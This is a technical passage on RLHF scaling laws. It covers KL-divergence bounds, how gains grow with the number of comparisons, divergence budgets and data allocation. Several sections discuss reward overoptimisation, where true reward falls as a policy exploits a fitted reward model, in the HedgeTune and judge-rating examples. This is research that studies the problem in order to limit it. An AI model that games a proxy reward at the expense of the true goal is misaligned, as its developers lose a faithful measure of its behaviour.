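The initial rise with √KL has a simple explanation when the reward is exact. Take the expression for the reward in terms of its tilted policy, r = (1/η)[log π⋆ − log π₀ + log Z], and subtract its average under π₀ from its average under π⋆. The term log Z cancels, which leaves

E_π⋆[r] − E_π₀[r] = (1/η)[KL(π⋆‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π⋆)].

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity and uses it to calculate the largest possible gain at any divergence. If the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises their mean by ησ² and leaves their spread unchanged. Both divergences then equal η²σ²/2, so the gain is exactly σ√(2KL).

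Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that a bound of this form holds whenever the rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The actual gain can be smaller than the bound. In the earlier threshold example, a divergence of 5.9 achieves 90% of the largest possible gain, so more divergence can add at most the remaining 10%.

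### A joint law for comparisons and divergence

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the number of comparisons. Its model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability ω, independently of the others. This probability measures how much the suitable responses to different prompts overlap, and therefore how much comparisons help with new prompts. The paper calls it p, but it is not the base mass.

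The base policy picks a suitable response without any information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can also use the labels from M comparisons, but developers must choose the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt. If the trained policy's average divergence from the base policy is at most K, its gain over μ is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2ωM)}).

The limit that K places on the gain follows from the KL inequality used earlier for reward errors. If R is the reward of the chosen response, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) under the base policy is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every positive t. The gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2, which equals σ√(2K) when t = √(2K)/σ.

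The number of comparisons M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and their labels give no information about any other response, since the rewards are independent. Choosing an uncompared response therefore earns μ on average. At best, a policy finds the highest-reward response among the compared ones that suit the prompt, and there are on average at most 2ωM of these. The expected reward of that response exceeds μ by at most log(1 + 2ωM)/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0, and minimising over t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2ωM)). This bound holds for every algorithm, whether the labels are exact or follow the Bradley–Terry model.

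Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this bound. Annotators compare every pair among about √(2M) responses once, which takes at most M comparisons. If the labels are exact, this reveals the full ranking. The base policy chooses uniformly among those of the ranked responses that suit the prompt. The trained policy draws up to e^K of the same responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one, which keeps its divergence within K. When K and ω√M are large, its gain is about

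σ√(2 min{K, log(ω√(2M))}).

With Bradley–Terry labels, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the loss from ranking errors disappears as the number of responses grows. For a fixed ω, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. The construction has nearly perfect coverage because the base policy produces only compared responses whenever any of them suit the prompt.

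### Choosing a divergence budget

The upper bound stops rising once the divergence K exceeds log(1 + 2ωM), where M is the number of comparisons, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(ωM). Under this rule, K would increase by 2.3 units with ten times as many comparisons. In best-of-N sampling, K is roughly log N − 1, so N can grow in proportion to M. For a tilted policy with normally distributed rewards, η should grow only like √(2 log(ωM))/σ.

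Solving the upper bound for K and M gives the least that any method needs for a given gain:

| Gain, in standard deviations | Divergence | Comparisons if ω = 1 | Comparisons if ω = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 320 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 45 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,500 | 149,000 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 134,000 | 13.4 million |

Huang and colleagues' earlier analysis of best-of-N leads to a similar rule. They prove that, in the worst case, the shortfall in plain reward is at least about 0.17√N times the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward. If the squared error falls as 1/M, N can grow in proportion to M without increasing this bound.

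The rule gives the budget's rate of growth but not its size, because developers do not know ω. The model also does not explain why exceeding the budget does harm. Its fitted reward is the average true reward given the labels, so a policy's true reward equals its fitted reward on average, and further optimisation cannot lower that average. The model therefore predicts a plateau, whereas Gao and colleagues observed a fall. They show that independent, normally distributed errors would not cause a fall either, and attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

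Developers who can obtain some true scores can search for the peak directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm for this, HedgeTune, based on a theorem that the true reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point. The paper states the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose fitted reward ranks between the top 1% and the top 0.01%, or in the top millionth, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward under best-of-N is then 0.01 at N = 1, 0.91 at 1,000, 0.10 at 100,000 and 1.00 at 10 million. Searching for a single peak is safe only if the relation between fitted and true reward is simpler than in this example.

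### Testing the law with a simulated judge

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the judge. They sampled responses to 1,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then fitted Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

The test used 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-N to these responses, or reweighted them to approximate the tilted policy. For each fitted model, they recorded the highest average gain in true reward at any optimisation strength they tried. They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the results from ten dataset sizes. The table shows the share of variation that each choice of f explained under tilting:

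| Fitted model | Labels | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The noisy labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the exact ones. Best-of-N gave similar results.

The experiment provides strong evidence that gains grow much more slowly than √M, but much weaker evidence that they grow as √log M rather than log M. With exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger models, but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. The two functions are hard to tell apart in this range, where √log M departs from a straight line in log M by at most 4% of its total rise.

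Whether gains grow with √log M or log M, extra data bring diminishing returns. Increasing the dataset from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises √log M from 3.55 to 3.86, or about 9%. This would add about 30% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons under the fitted √log M curve, and 37% under the log M curve. Doubling √log M from its value at 300,000 comparisons would require 300,000⁴ comparisons, or about 8 × 10²¹.

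Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the number of steps rose from one to 500. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training.

The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, and Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to find each peak. They therefore did not directly test the rule for choosing K. At N = 8,192, the largest value they tried, K is about 8, well below log 300,000, which is 12.6.

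### Beyond normal rewards, simulated judges and reweighting

The true rewards in the experiment were not exactly normal, with longer tails towards low rewards on the four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The upper bound allows for this because its proof needs only a limit on the upper tail. The lower bound relies on there always being better responses to find, as there are under a normal distribution, so it would fail if rewards had a fixed maximum.

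Assuming that rewards are independent is a more serious simplification. If they were, a reward model could learn nothing about responses missing from the comparisons, and almost none of the test responses would have appeared there. The gains must have come from generalisation, which the theory represents only through ω, so the experiment supports the formula more than the mechanism behind it. The theory also doesn't cover heavy-tailed reward errors, which Kwa and colleagues analysed.

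Results from a simulated judge may not carry over to people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reward-model accuracy on human comparisons rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but followed no such simple pattern on a second dataset. In *WorldPM* (2025), loss on adversarial tests fell as a power law with more training data, but loss on crowdsourced preferences from Chatbot Arena did not fall for any model between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters.

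Reweighting existing responses also avoids the difficulties of training a policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several methods on summarisation and on responding safely to harmful prompts, and compared the results with their theoretical limit. Best-of-N came close to the limit, but PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that compares several responses to each prompt) fell well below it at every divergence tested. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that PPO gained much less than best-of-N with the same reward model. The formula may therefore overestimate how much a trained policy gains from a given divergence.

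Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with online DPO, using smaller language models as reward models and a 32-billion-parameter judge for evaluation. In one run, the judge's rating of the policy peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict how well it would train a policy. A version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Their divergence measurements do not establish a safe threshold.

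### Slow growth and fast convergence

The total gain can grow like √log M while the regularised gap shrinks like 1/n. The gap compares the learned policy with the tilted policy at a fixed η, whereas the joint law measures the gain over the base policy as η increases with the number of comparisons, so the target policy also changes.

Suppose the rewards are normal with σ = 1 and developers fix η at 2. The tilted policy then gains 2 over the base policy with a divergence of 2. More comparisons can quickly bring the learned policy close to this target, but they cannot raise the regularised objective above the target's value. To gain 3, developers have to raise η to 3, which increases the divergence to 4.5 and the minimum number of comparisons in the joint law 14-fold. Doubling the dataset from 300,000 comparisons can halve the gap to a fixed target, but it raises √log M by less than 3%.

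### Dividing a budget

Developers also have to divide their budget between human comparisons and the prompts and responses used to train the policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the objective measured on a sample and the true KL-regularised objective. For X prompts with k sampled responses each, rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed policy, the difference is at most

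(1 + 2τ/η)[√(ℓ/(2X)) + √(ℓ/(2Xk))] + √(C_π E) + clipping error,

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ℓ = log(4/δ). Here E is the mean squared error of the fitted reward on its training distribution and C_π is the policy's average coverage ratio. The threshold τ limits log(π/π₀) for each response, a common way to stabilise training that slightly changes the objective. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) studies the same question through algorithmic stability, which measures how much a change in the data alters the result.

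If every response uses the same amount of the budget, the bound is best with one response per prompt, because increasing k, the number of responses per prompt, with Xk fixed makes the first square root larger and leaves the second unchanged. If reading a new prompt uses ρ times as much of the budget as generating a response, the best k is ρ^(2/3), or 1 if that is larger. For example, when ρ is 8, the best k is 4.

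Hou and colleagues found that policies generally improved as PPO used more responses per prompt, with most of the gain achieved by about four responses. This is consistent with the bound because they enlarged the batch along with the number of responses instead of holding compute fixed. Using several responses per prompt can also improve the training signal, but the bound covers only how accurately a sample measures the objective.

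Additional prompts and responses do nothing to reduce the reward error √(C_π E), which depends on the comparisons. Tang and colleagues derive no rule for the number of comparisons, but one follows if E falls like 1/M. Write the sampling error as u/√X and the reward error as v/√M, and let c_X and c_M be the costs of a prompt and a comparison. For a fixed total cost, the sum is smallest when

M/X = [v c_X/(u c_M)]^(2/3).

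If a comparison costs 100 times as much as a prompt and u = v, this means about one comparison for every 22 prompts. If poor coverage makes v 100 times as large as u, it means one comparison per prompt.

These formulas include the number of prompts but not their quality. Hou and colleagues found that adding new prompts to the comparison data improved the reward model more than adding responses to existing ones. For policy training, they recommend a moderate number of high-quality prompts. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when developers increased newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.
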